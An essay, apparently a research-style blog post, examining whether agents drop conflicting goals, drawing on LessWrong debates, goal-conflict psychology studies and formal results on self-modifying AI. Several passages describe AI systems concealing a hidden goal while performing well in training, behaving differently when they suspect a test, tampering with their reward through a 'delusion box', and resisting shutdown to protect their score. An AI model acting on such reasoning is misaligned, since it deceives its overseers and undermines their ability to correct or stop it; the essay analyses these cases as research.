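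One response, which nostalgebraist's critic Vladimir Nesov described as the standard position, is that humans have a fixed goal too, only a very complicated one. But if every pattern of changing desires counts as pursuing one sufficiently complicated goal, we learn very little about an AI from the fact that it has a fixed goal. Another participant, interstice, drew a comparison with physics. You can calculate a ball's path step by step from Newton's laws, or find the path that minimises a quantity called the action, and get the same result. Similarly, a society of humanlike AIs that bargained with each other might act, as a whole, as if it had a single fixed goal, though none of the AIs had such a goal.

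Nesov replied that AIs that start without fixed goals will probably build or become agents that have them, because such agents are best at achieving things and make consistent decisions. TurnTrout, another participant, asked why consistent decisions should require fixed goals, and said that nobody had observed an AI with a single goal active in every situation.

A better reply, I think it is fair to say on the evidence of the debate, starts from how developers train AI systems.

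The argument is that a system that meets only a few kinds of situation can get by on habits, as a calculator does, but one that keeps meeting unfamiliar situations in training has to invent new habits as it goes. Those new habits will earn reward only if a mechanism in the system keeps directing them at the same target, so training will tend to produce such a mechanism.

This gives a mechanism that doesn't depend on the AI choosing to change itself. But good performance in training doesn't reveal what the AI is aiming at, because an AI that understood what its trainers were rewarding could perform just as well while wanting something else entirely. A critic also complained that the argument was close to circular, since its defenders could always say that an AI without a fixed goal hadn't had varied enough training. Even if the argument succeeds, it explains only why a goal would be stable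 during training, not whether the AI would keep that goal once it could edit it.

An agent whose goal can change does not necessarily have humanlike values. Donald Hobson, replying to nostalgebraist, imagined a paperclip maximiser that would permanently switch to making staples if it ever saw a walrus wearing a hat.

### Goals that people decide to keep

Some people give themselves fairly fixed goals. Lukas Gloor, writing about ethics on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these *life goals*. A life goal is a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an "optimizing mindset". That includes looking for better ways to pursue the objective, pursuing it in every part of life, and wanting to prevent changes to it.

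Gloor contrasts life goals with *life plans*, which people pursue less strategically and usually to meet some need. A doctor may care a great deal about saving lives on the ward but never consider whether changing careers or donating money would save more. Saving lives is part of her life plan. It would become a life goal if she arranged everything else around it and took care to keep doing so.

In Gloor's definition, wanting something for its own sake and trying to keep wanting it are separate conditions, and a goal can meet the first without the second. The definition also requires only that the person try to preserve the goal. Gloor accepts that even the most dedicated people may abandon a life goal if things go badly enough, and that replacing one is a failure by the old goal's standard. The claim that people keep their life goals could therefore be false, which the second commenter's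 stricter definition of "terminal" doesn't allow.

People adopt life goals partly by deciding to. Gloor's example is marriage, in its most idealistic form, where a couple turn a looser relationship into a shared life goal. They make a promise because they know their feelings might change. Compatibility plays some part, since Gloor thinks people are less likely to take on an identity that immediately harms their other needs. But once committed, they can come to see such hardships as "difficult but meaningful". Such a goal survives through commitment and may conflict with much else in the person's life.

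The fixed part of a life goal can also be a method for choosing aims. Someone might resolve to act on whatever they would conclude after thinking for a very long time under ideal conditions. Their particular aims could then change completely while the life goal stayed the same. Gloor calls such goals *indirectly specified*. The first commenter's goal of being happy similarly leaves open what the agent will pursue.

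### Telling the kinds apart

The first commenter suggested that an agent could tell you whether a goal seemed terminal to it, and how strongly. The second doubted this, because a system can have goals without being intelligent enough to explain them. People aren't very reliable at this either. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky observes that people rarely drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know it has none left, but often become confused when they talk about goals in the abstract. Their behavior when a means stops working is probably better evidence of which goals are terminal than what they say.

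In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalize this test. They define agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 25% chance of slipping the opposite way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

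$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3, so it goes right. Now make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and let it learn this. It will start choosing left in order to end up on the right. The mouse therefore cares in some way about where it ends up.

To find out whether the mouse cares about being on the right-hand square for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the connection between position and cheese, for example by giving the mouse cheese at random wherever it stands. If changes to the ice no longer affect its choices, its interest in the square was instrumental. If it still adjusts its steps to end up on the right, it wants to be there for some other reason, possibly for its own sake. The experimenter could then test the mouse's interest in cheese by offering cheese with no nourishment in it. If the mouse kept seeking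 it, it would want more than the calories.

The same test helps with one of Gloor's harder cases, a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments close to her house. He suspects she adopted the goal to cope. If treatment removed her fear and she started booking holidays, he would be right. If she still preferred to stay near home, the goal would be hers in a stronger sense, whatever first led her to it.

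A goal can be terminal to a degree. A novelist might write for twenty hours a week while her books sell, and for five if nobody would ever pay for or read another word. Roughly a quarter of her effort then seems to come from wanting to write for its own sake. This kind of degree differs from Ngo's, which would depend on how many of her other goals rely on writing.

A goal may seem to survive the loss of its usefulness only because the agent can't adapt. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would carry on as before if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, and that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would also carry on until someone retrained them. For this reason they usually count the training process as part of the agent. An observer can rule out this explanation by leaving the goal useless and changing the best way to achieve it, then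 seeing whether the agent adjusts. A retired baker who still wakes at four with nothing to do has a habit, but he probably wants to bake if he buys a second oven, finds a new flour supplier and gives the loaves away.

The agent also has to believe that the goal will never be useful again. A paperclip maximiser that expects to need steel next year will keep hoarding it even if steel is useless this year, and one that suspects it is being tested may behave however it thinks the observer would like.

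## Whether conflict between goals is a reason to drop one

The no-conflict argument works only if conflict between goals gives an agent a reason to drop one. A small invented example shows whether this is true for an agent that weighs all its goals in one utility function and judges changes by its present goals.

### Two goals and ten units

The agent has 10 units of some resource, such as hours, to divide between goals A and B. If A gets $a$ units and B gets $b$, its utility is

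$$U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b = 10$$

Because of the square roots, each extra unit used for a goal adds less than the one before, just as a tenth hour of gardening in a day usually adds less than the ninth. The goals conflict completely, since any unit used for A can't be used for B.

| What the agent does | Units for A | Units for B | Utility by its present goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both goals and splits evenly | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
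| Keeps both goals but favours A | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Deletes B | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split is best and scores about 4.47. If the agent deletes B, it will spend everything on A and score about 3.16, or about 1.31 less. Giving B even a single unit is better than giving it nothing. The conflict is a reason to compromise, which the agent can do without deleting either goal.

The result holds for any number of units, not just 10. With $R$ units, the agent scores $\sqrt{2R}$ if it keeps both goals and $\sqrt{R}$ if it deletes B, so deleting B lowers its score by about 29%.

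Under the compromise, each goal reaches only 71% of what it would reach with all 10 units, whereas an agent left with only A would satisfy its one goal as fully as it could. An agent that cared about the share of its desires it satisfied might delete B for that reason, but this would be an extra goal, like the Buddhist's wish to have only desires that the world can meet. Judging each option by the goals the agent would have afterwards wouldn't be enough to favour deletion here, because the agent with one goal would score 3.16 by that goal and the agent with two would score 4.47 by its two goals combined.

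More resources would ease this conflict, but not every conflict. Gorges and Grund distinguish conflicts over limited resources from inherent conflicts, in which the goals themselves, or the ways of reaching them, are incompatible. A person who wants relationships between equals and also wants to dominate people can't resolve that conflict by finding more time. If there is no middle option, an agent with such goals can keep both and do whatever scores higher in each case, like the system that plays chess and checkers.

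### Goals that never change a choice

The cost of deleting a goal can be written generally. Let $a^*$ be the best action by the agent's whole utility function $U$, and let $a_{-B}$ be the action it would take without goal B. The expected loss from deleting B is

$$L_B = \mathbb{E}\left[U(a^*) - U(a_{-B})\right]$$

$L_B$ is never negative, and it is zero if B never changes which action is best. The agent has a reason to delete B only if the disadvantage of keeping it is greater than $L_B$.

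Suppose the agent with 10 units has a third goal, happiness, which it achieves exactly as far as it achieves A and B. Its utility becomes

$$U = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \left(\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}\right) = 2\left(\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}\right)$$

Every score has doubled, but the even split is still best. If the agent deletes happiness, which conflicts with nothing, it will still split its units evenly and lose nothing, even by the measure that included happiness. So $L$ is zero for happiness. Deleting B, which conflicts with A at every step, would lower the agent's score by about 0.46 on that measure, even if happiness still counted B, because the agent would then give 8 units to A and only 2 to B. Freedom from conflict therefore doesn't protect a goal in this agent, which has a small reason to delete such a goal if storing it takes any memory.

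Everitt and colleagues considered having the utility function punish every self-modification, but preferred not to rely on this, partly because some edits are useful. For example, some edits save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same. Deleting a redundant goal is an edit of this kind.

The result requires happiness to rise in exact proportion to the other goals. If happiness were instead the square of $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, it would never conflict with A or B over how to divide the units, but it would change the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent could exchange its 10 units for a coin toss that gives it either 32 units or nothing. Without happiness, it would refuse, because the toss has an expected utility of 4 and the 10 units have a utility of 4.47. With happiness, it would accept, because the toss is worth 36 and the 10 units about 24.5. Deleting happiness would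 therefore make the agent refuse a toss that its current goals favor.

Deleting a goal that is always outweighed changes an agent's behavior as little as deleting one that always agrees with its other goals. A commenter on Ngo's essay *Value systematization* gave the example of a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing somebody in public. He cares more about money and power, and killing would ruin his chances of both, so he never acts on the urge. The commenter thought he would do well to condition himself out of it and stop including it in his calculations. If the urge would occasionally outweigh his other goals, he could rewrite it to count only on those occasions.

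This is the best argument that conflict can be a reason to drop a goal. But it only works if the goal would lose in every situation the agent might face, and an agent unsure about its future will seldom know that. A psychopath who expects to be penniless and dying one day does not know that the urge will always lose. The goals best protected from removal are those that sometimes change what the agent does, and many of them conflict with other goals.

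### When conflict is expensive enough

The agent in the example can divide its effort between goals without wasting any, but a real agent might not be able to. Someone who writes a novel in the mornings and a dissertation in the afternoons may spend an hour each day remembering where they left off.

If dividing effort wastes $w$ units of utility, the compromise scores $4.47 - w$. Once $w$ exceeds about 1.31, the agent does better by deleting B, even by its present goals. To reach that threshold, the agent would have to lose half of its 10 units of resources to switching between goals, because 5 units split evenly score exactly as much as 10 units used on A.

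Even then, the agent can do better than deleting B by spending everything on A and leaving B in its utility function. It still scores 3.16, as it would if it had deleted B, and it can return to B if things change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A becomes impossible before the agent has spent anything. If that happens, an agent that kept B will switch to it and score 3.16, while an agent that deleted B will score nothing. Keeping B is therefore worth an expected 0.32.

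If pursuing two goals at once is wasteful, an agent has a reason to pursue one at a time. The waste is a reason to delete a goal only if it comes from having both, as when the agent keeps reconsidering how to divide its time or can't trust itself to ignore one of them. A recovering gambler may reasonably wish he had no desire to gamble, because he knows he can't just choose not to act on it.

*The Take Control Course*, a paper on a group therapy, describes how conflict between goals can harm people. It draws on perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as an attempt to keep what one perceives close to what one wants. According to the theory, lasting conflict between goals undermines control. One client with anxiety wanted to let her daughter do normal things but also wanted to keep her safe, so she was reluctant to let her out of the house. The paper adds that many parents probably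 have both goals and balance them reasonably well. They fare better than she does because they handle the conflict differently, and nobody would advise her to stop caring about her daughter's safety.

When a person has more than two goals, looking only for conflicting pairs can miss indirect benefits. Going to the gym may take time from a person's work but help them sleep, which helps their work. *Some evidence for the usefulness of an optimal foraging theory perspective* (2017) proposes a single index for how good a whole set of goals is, based on the value of each goal, the chance of achieving it, and what the person gives up by pursuing it. Removing a goal that conflicts with another could lower the set's score on such an index.

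### Agents made of parts

All of this assumes that the agent adds up its goals. Some AI researchers instead think of a mind's motivations as *shards*, parts that each push for something different, and think the mind's behaviour results from a kind of negotiation among them. On this view, whether conflict endangers a goal depends on how the negotiation works.

Suppose an agent has three parts, P, Q and R, and 12 units to divide among them. Each part has its own goal and scores the square root of the units it gets. With an even split, each gets 4 units and scores 2, so the total is 6. If P and Q remove R, they each get 6 units and score about 2.45. The total falls to about 4.90, so an agent that chose by total score would keep all three. But if the parts decide edits by majority vote and each considers only its own score, P and Q will vote to delete R.

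For an agent like this, conflict is a reason to drop a goal. If R had needed no units, P and Q would have gained nothing by removing it. The no-conflict argument is therefore much stronger for an agent whose parts compete than for one with a single utility function. It is also much less reassuring, because deleting R leaves the agent as a whole worse off, as measured by the sum of its goals.

Small changes to the rules reverse the outcome:

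- If every part has a veto, R blocks its own removal.
- If removing R wastes a unit, P and Q would get only 5.5 units each. They do better to let R stay with half a unit, which leaves them 5.75 each.
- If P can be tempted away from Q, the coalition may never form. An offer of 7 units to P and 5 to R suits both of them better than P's alliance with Q and R's removal, and then Q is the one with nothing.

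In the last case, all three parts conflict equally, so which goal is dropped depends on which parts reach an agreement first, not on conflict alone.

Ngo accepts much of the shard picture but thinks its supporters overlook how far such negotiations could change an agent's motivations. In *Value systematization*, he suggests the negotiations could produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. R's half a unit would be an example. An observer might then find that the goal still existed but have trouble seeing its effects.

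### Narrow values absorbed into broader ones

Ngo mainly discusses a different way an agent might lose a goal, which he calls *value systematization*. In this process, the agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone who has always valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects on people's welfare, and start lying whenever it is useful. They still value honesty, but as an instrumental goal rather than a terminal one.

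On this account, simplicity competes with *conservatism*, which here means preserving the values and goals the agent already has. Ngo thinks few people become utilitarians because doing so would mean giving up too many judgments they care about. Widening one's concern from friends and family to strangers is also a form of systematization, but a more conservative one.

Conflict matters because it exposes gaps in an agent's values. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from a larger group towards one person, but wrong to push somebody onto the tracks for the same purpose. People who also see no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands can't keep all three judgments, and the judgments don't determine which one to give up. A broader value could determine that, but it would change some of the judgments.

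A critic asked why a mind that values X, Y and Z would replace them with a simpler value W that would generate all three. The critic argued that the mind would gain nothing by switching. It could use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, and check now and then that W still serves X, Y and Z. The critic thought people nevertheless drift towards broader values because they forget which values were the shortcuts.

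The critic thought that a mind with two conflicting values could add them together and do whatever scores highest. Even people who live by moral rules hesitate and then act when their rules clash, and their choice shows which rule they valued more.

Ngo replied that this misdescribes such people, since they reject adding up scores and often have no procedure for handling conflicts. The critic answered that one can write a rule against killing as a utility function, and that people who refuse to calculate may still implicitly weigh their rules in a similar way.

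The two sides partly have different agents in mind. The critic is right about an agent that already has a precise utility function. The formula $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ sets an exact rate of exchange between A and B, so when they conflict, the agent only has to work out the best split. But an agent may have no such rate until a conflict makes it choose one, and a single choice under pressure hardly shows that it had a rate all along. A person who breaks a promise in order to help a stranger might have kept it on another day.

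Even so, an agent can fill the gap without absorbing its narrow values into a broad one. Another participant suggested that it could add a special case in which one rule overrides the other. Chess experts learn in roughly this way, and their rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as they improve. Richardson's doctor also keeps both her ends and makes one more specific. Conflict leads to systematization mainly in agents that strongly prefer simple values, and Ngo notes that people feel little urge to systematize their taste in food.

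His examples for AI suggest that values don't have to conflict to be systematized. An AI that values both forming emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize the two into a goal of gaining influence over people. These values go together well, and their similarity makes it possible to combine them.

Ngo also describes the opposite process, *value concretization*, in which a value becomes narrower. If developers train an AI that wants resources in settings where money is the only resource, the wider goal may shrink to a goal of getting money. The two processes can combine to remove a value that doesn't fit with the others. Suppose an AI has five values, and four of them are special cases of one broader value. The fifth is now complicated by comparison, so training that favours simplicity may discard it, even if it never conflicted with the others.

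The same pressure could remove a goal that rarely affects what an AI does. Ngo considers an AI that behaves well only so it can pursue a hidden goal later. If the hidden goal almost never alters its actions, training might replace that goal with a direct wish to behave well, because that is simpler. This resembles deleting the redundant goal of happiness, except that training makes the change and the AI's present goals don't influence it.

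Ngo agrees that the whole account is very speculative. He also expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, since they will have more room to store complicated values.

### What people do with conflicting goals

In *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), Emmons and King asked 88 undergraduates in two studies to list 15 things they were typically trying to do and to rate how much these strivings conflicted. Students who reported more conflict also reported more depression, negative feelings and physical complaints, and had made more visits to the health centre in the past year.

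The students' ratings of conflict were stable a year later. The ratings would probably have fallen if conflict usually made people drop a goal. This evidence is indirect, because a student who replaced one conflicting goal with another would give similar ratings both times. In a third study, Emmons and King sampled undergraduates' thoughts and activities at random over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on conflicting strivings but spent more time thinking about them. Conflict seemed to make it harder for students to pursue a goal, but they still wanted it.

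Later research is less clear about how much harm conflict does. *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Gray and colleagues that linked goal conflict to more distress and, less strongly, to lower well-being. In *Goal conflict and well-being*, Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015) reviewed four related problems and found the evidence weakest for goal conflict and stronger for ambivalence, or mixed feelings about a single goal.

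Moberly and Dickson (2018), in *Goal conflict, ambivalence and psychological distress*, followed 210 undergraduates for a month. Students with more conflict between their goals had more symptoms of depression and anxiety at the time, but conflict didn't predict whether their symptoms would get worse. Among students with little ambivalence, those with more conflict had a larger fall in anxiety. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, found almost no direct effect of conflict on life satisfaction (a standardised coefficient of −0.01), but they did find an indirect effect.

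People also have ways of living with conflicting goals. One is *goal shielding*, in which thinking about one goal makes a competing goal harder to bring to mind. A man writing a report may go hours without thinking about his half-built shed, which lets him put the report first without giving up on the shed.

*You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022) describes an experiment by Mayer and Freund in which participants had too little time for two goals and withdrew effort from one, either for good or with the prospect of returning to it. Both arrangements reduced the feeling of conflict, but people regretted the temporary one less. Both groups came to value that goal less, and the drop was larger for those who couldn't return to it. This looks rather like Elster's fox, who thinks less of the grapes once he can't have them.

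Some participants who had only shelved the goal resumed it when they got the chance. They had valued the two goals more equally at the start than those who didn't resume it. This fits the arithmetic, in which an agent gives up more by dropping a goal that often outweighs the other than by dropping one that almost never does.

People often find it easier to stop working on a goal than to stop wanting it. Kappes and Schattke describe *frozen goals*, which people have stopped working on but still care about. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, depression and anxiety.

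The largest body of evidence is about *goal disengagement*, or letting a goal go. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. Things that make a goal less attractive or less attainable correlated only modestly with letting it go ($r = 0.14$ across 10,240 people). The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

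Some particular predictors were stronger:

| Predictor of letting a goal go | Correlation | People | Studies or samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that the goal is unsuitable | 0.45 | 837 | 3 |
| Seeing the situation as a threat | 0.42 | 1,342 | 3 |
| An *action crisis*, being torn over whether to continue | 0.36 | 3,128 | 7 |

None of the three is a conflict between two goals. An action crisis is a conflict about one goal, and usually follows repeated setbacks. These results give more support to the first commenter's belief that people revise goals that look hopeless than to the belief that they revise goals that clash. The two kinds of goal can overlap, since *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* points out that competing tasks and lack of time can make an everyday goal unattainable.

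Letting go of a goal seems to help people a little. In Riddell and colleagues' analysis, it was associated with less stress ($r = -0.25$), less anxiety ($r = -0.21$) and less depression ($r = -0.14$), but had no reliable link to positive well-being. Taking up a new goal was linked to positive well-being ($r = 0.26$). An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people also found that well-being correlated more strongly with taking up a new goal (0.19) than with letting one go (0.08). Letting go may not suit everyone, since *Goal adjustment capacities and health* (2017) linked it to slightly more depressive symptoms in groups at risk of depression.

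These numbers are rough. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because results varied greatly between studies and only about 36% were longitudinal or experimental. Much of the research also uses a questionnaire about how easily people let go of goals in general, so it is weaker evidence about what happened to any particular goal.

### From people to agents that can edit their goals

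People may want many of the things they list in such studies partly as a means to something else. Giving one up can then be just a change of plan, like the woman's decision not to see a film, so it is weak evidence that conflict makes people drop terminal goals.

People also can't delete a desire by deciding to. Much of the distress that accompanies conflict may come from still wanting what one has stopped pursuing, as with frozen goals. An agent that can rewrite itself could remove the desire along with the effort, so it might drop goals that a person would be stuck with. But it could also remove the distress and keep both goals. An agent that judged by its present goals would prefer this second edit wherever it was available, because it avoids the harm of the conflict without giving up the 1.31.

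The correlations with well-being don't carry over directly to a paperclip maximiser either. If people feel better after giving up a goal, that is a good reason to give one up for someone who wants to feel better. A paperclip maximiser has that reason only if feeling bad reduces the number of paperclips.

The order in which people try remedies is more likely to carry over to machines, because it doesn't depend on having feelings. Unlike permanent deletion, compromise, taking turns and shelving a goal all let the agent return to it later, which gives any agent with limited time and an uncertain future, human or machine, a reason to prefer them. The human habit of valuing a goal less after giving it up may not carry over, since an agent that could inspect its own goals might notice the change and reverse it.

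## What happens to an agent whose goal is to be happy or to maximise utility

According to the no-conflict argument, an agent would keep the goals of being happy and being a utility maximiser because they do not conflict with anything else it might want. Both phrases have more than one meaning, and whether the goals conflict with others depends on which meaning is intended.

### Two readings of "being a utility maximiser"

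On one reading, "maximise utility" describes how an agent chooses. A paperclip maximiser picks whichever action leads to the most expected paperclips, but its utility function gives it no points for choosing this way. It scores 1,000 for 1,000 paperclips whether they come from careful calculation or a lucky accident. Being a maximiser in this sense can't conflict with wanting paperclips, but only because it isn't one of the agent's goals. A driver's habit of checking the map doesn't conflict with her wish to reach Leeds for the same reason.

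On the other reading, maximising utility is itself a goal, and the agent wants a high score from whatever utility function it has. Such an agent judges outcomes by the goals it will have later, so it doesn't care whether it raises its total by improving the world or by changing the function. The green paperclip maker would need a goal like this to convert to blue in return for nothing.

We can picture this agent as having two layers. The upper layer is the desire for a high score, and the lower layer is the function that assigns the score, such as one point per paperclip. This function guides the agent's day-to-day actions, but the agent can rewrite it whenever it likes.

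In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that utility maximisation can't be an overriding end that every agent always has. If every action counts as maximising utility, we learn nothing about an agent from being told it has this end. If it is a real end, the agent should be able to compare its drawbacks with those of other ends. But in comparing them, the agent treats utility maximisation as something it could give up, which is impossible if every agent always has this end. Piper accepts that a person can consistently have it as one end among several.

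The first half of this dilemma, which treats maximising as only a way of choosing, is right. The second half seems less convincing for machines. A programmer could put the wish for a high score in the upper layer and never have the agent weigh it against anything, and I can't see a contradiction in that. The problem is what the agent would then do to its other goals.

### Why the agent rewrites its other goals

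Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of agent, the one they call hedonistic. (The name has nothing to do with pleasure.) They assume that:

- each step has a utility between 0 and 1;
- each later step counts for less than the one before, by a constant factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1;
- the agent can give itself a new utility function at every step, and one of those available, $u'$, gives a score of 1 to everything;
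- what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has edited itself.

The proof has three steps:

1. No step can score more than 1. So whatever the agent does, its total can't exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Suppose the agent's policy is to install $u'$ at every step. Since $u'$ now does the scoring, every step scores exactly 1.
3. The total for this policy is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the upper limit from step 1, so no other policy can do better.

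If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the limit is 10. A hedonistic chess agent that expected to average 0.6 per step would expect a discounted total of 6 from honest play and 10 from the edit.

The theorem's heading, "Hedonistic agents self-modify", slightly overstates the result, which is that rewriting its own utility function is one of the best policies for such an agent. Rewriting is strictly better if the agent has any chance of scoring below 1 at some step under its original function, as nearly every agent with a worthwhile goal does. An agent certain to score 1 at every step would gain nothing from the change.

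The proof also does not determine what the agent does in the world. After installing $u'$, the agent could keep playing brilliant chess or resign every game, and its total would be the same.

In the proof, the agent predicts its later actions as though its edits had no effect on them, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the result also holds for a version that predicts the effects correctly. That version foresees that it will stop trying to win, but makes the edit anyway because the utility function it will have by then gives losing the maximum score.

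Such an agent's behaviour after the edit is less clear. Everitt and colleagues say that in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score, and could be hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, which is a very simple example. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

They don't work out when each case would arise, but it would depend partly on how the agent counts the time after a shutdown. Suppose the agent scores 1 at every step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and somebody plans to switch it off after five steps. If it counts nothing after the shutdown, its total falls from 10 to about 4.1, so it has a strong reason to resist. If it still counts a score of 1 for every step after the shutdown, its total stays at 10.

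### A million points and no paperclips

The loss is easier to see with larger numbers than the theorem allows. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can either keep its goal and make 1,000 paperclips or rewrite its goal so that every outcome scores 1,000,000. After the rewrite it has no reason to make paperclips, so it makes none.

| What the agent does | Paperclips made | Score by present goals | Score by later goals |
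|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrites the goal | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that wants whatever function it has to score highly will rewrite that function so that it always does. It would do this whether the function originally rewarded stamps or cures for malaria, because a function that can score low never scores higher than one that can't. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with every other goal, although it was supposed to conflict with none.

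The first commenter in the LessWrong exchange correctly predicted that this agent would keep its wish for a high score and drop its other goals. The commenter also expected the agent to replace those goals with new ones that would make it happy in turn, but this agent does not need to replace them.

If an agent gave up wanting a high score before the rewrite, it would go on making paperclips and score 1,000. The agent still wants a high score when it makes this choice, so it counts the result as a loss of 999,000 points and keeps the wish. This is again the standard account, with the upper layer as the present goal, and not the reason the commenter gave.

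A less drastic edit would add a million points to every outcome and keep the one point per paperclip. Adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change which action is best, so the agent would still make its 1,000 paperclips, and it would score 1,001,000, which is more than a flat million. But a flat two million would be higher still, and two million plus one point per paperclip would be higher than that, so if scores have no limit, there is no best edit.

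If scores are limited to between 0 and 1, keeping the goal of making paperclips conflicts with maximising the score. Suppose an agent can make 60% of the paperclips it would ideally like. If its new function gives 0.999 unconditionally and up to 0.001 for paperclips, it will score 0.9996. If the function gives 1 whatever happens, it will score 1. An agent that cares only about its score will choose the second function, abandoning paperclips to gain 0.0004.

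The conflict can therefore be very small. If an agent's upper layer also contained even a slight desire for paperclips, the agent could do well by padding its scores and carrying on as before. But the paperclips would then depend on that extra desire, because the wish for a high score alone would still have got rid of them.

### An AI that feeds itself reward

An agent can also raise its score by falsifying the information used to calculate it. Hibbard describes a *delusion box*, proposed by Ring and Orseau, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. If the observations include a reward, the agent can use the box to set that reward to its maximum. This is usually called *wireheading*, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could press a switch to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

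Ring and Orseau argue that an agent built to maximise reward would use the box once it was sure enough that the box existed. Let $p$ be its confidence that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $rp + (1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. If $r$ is 0.6, using the box is better whenever

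$$p > 0.6p + (1 - p)$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 0.71. The agent can explore until it is that confident. (Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs, although they are written formally.)

Until the agent finds the box, its goal of reward seems compatible with its designers' goals. A chess agent gets its reward by winning, so wanting reward and wanting to win lead to the same moves. The two goals lead to different actions once the agent discovers an easier way to get reward. An agent's goals can therefore seem free of conflict only because it hasn't yet seen all its options.

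Miller and colleagues think an agent like this keeps its original goal. They imagine an AI that is supposed to achieve some goal X and has a "utilometer", a memory unit that records its progress. It finds that it can get a higher number by tampering with the unit than by achieving X. If X had been its final goal, they argue, it would have judged the tampering by X and rejected it. So the designers were wrong about the goal, because the AI's final goal was always a high number and X was a means to it.

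Here the difference can show up in the agent's design before anyone offers it a box, so this need not be another case of deciding after the fact that a goal was never terminal. Hibbard recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world, which it learns from what it observes and does, instead of directly from its observations. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, so a film of happy dogs wouldn't be a substitute.

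In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent watches a switch and has to predict its next position, which is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth. If it keeps watching, it is right 87.5% of the time. If it uses the delusion box, it can no longer see the switch and is right only half the time. Using the box would lower the agent's utility, so it doesn't use it. Hibbard shows this for two small examples and doesn't claim a general proof, but they are enough to show that an agent that maximises utility won't necessarily use the box.

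### What "happy" could mean

Happiness is also ambiguous. It can mean pleasure, which is a feeling; satisfaction with one's life, which is a judgement that it is going well; or having one's goals met, which is a fact about the world and might not involve any feeling.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone could spend the rest of their life floating in a tank, believing that everything was real. Nozick thought that people had good reasons to refuse. One was that they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

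Suppose a marine biologist wants to save a coral reef. The real reef would die whether she entered the machine, which would convince her that she had saved it, or accepted an edit to her goals that would make her want it dead.

| What "happy" means | Does the machine make her happy? | Does the edit make her happy? |
|---|---|---|
| She feels pleasure | Yes | Only if it also changes her feelings |
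| She is satisfied with her life | Yes | Yes, by her new standards |
| She has met whatever goals she has at the time | No, she still wants a living reef | Yes |
| She has met the goals she has now | No | No |

Pleasure is the goal that most obviously conflicts with an agent's other goals. In *Choosing Ends* (2008, revised from a 1994 essay), the philosopher David Schmidtz describes Bob, who thinks of being high on drugs as good in itself. The drugs make Bob less able to pursue his other goals and less committed to them, and other people stop depending on him.

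Satisfaction with one's life can conflict with other goals less obviously. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. He may be as satisfied as he can be, but he might have been capable of more satisfaction if he had chosen differently. Years of devotion to chess have changed his standards without a machine or an edit.

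The machine can supply every kind of happiness except having one's goals met, because it gives false evidence about the reef and does nothing for the reef. But an edit can supply that kind by changing what counts as success. Only the goal in the last row of the table is safe from both the machine and the edit. However, the goal in that row rewards exactly the same outcomes as her wish to save the reef, so it isn't a further goal that could outlast the wish.

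People's reluctance to enter the machine may come partly from attachment to their existing lives. If the biologist learned that she had been in it for twenty years, and that her reef and her friends were all inside, she might decide to stay. That would weaken any argument that uses the machine to prove that pleasure isn't all that matters. But the no-conflict argument requires only that someone outside the machine can want a living reef and see that going in won't help.

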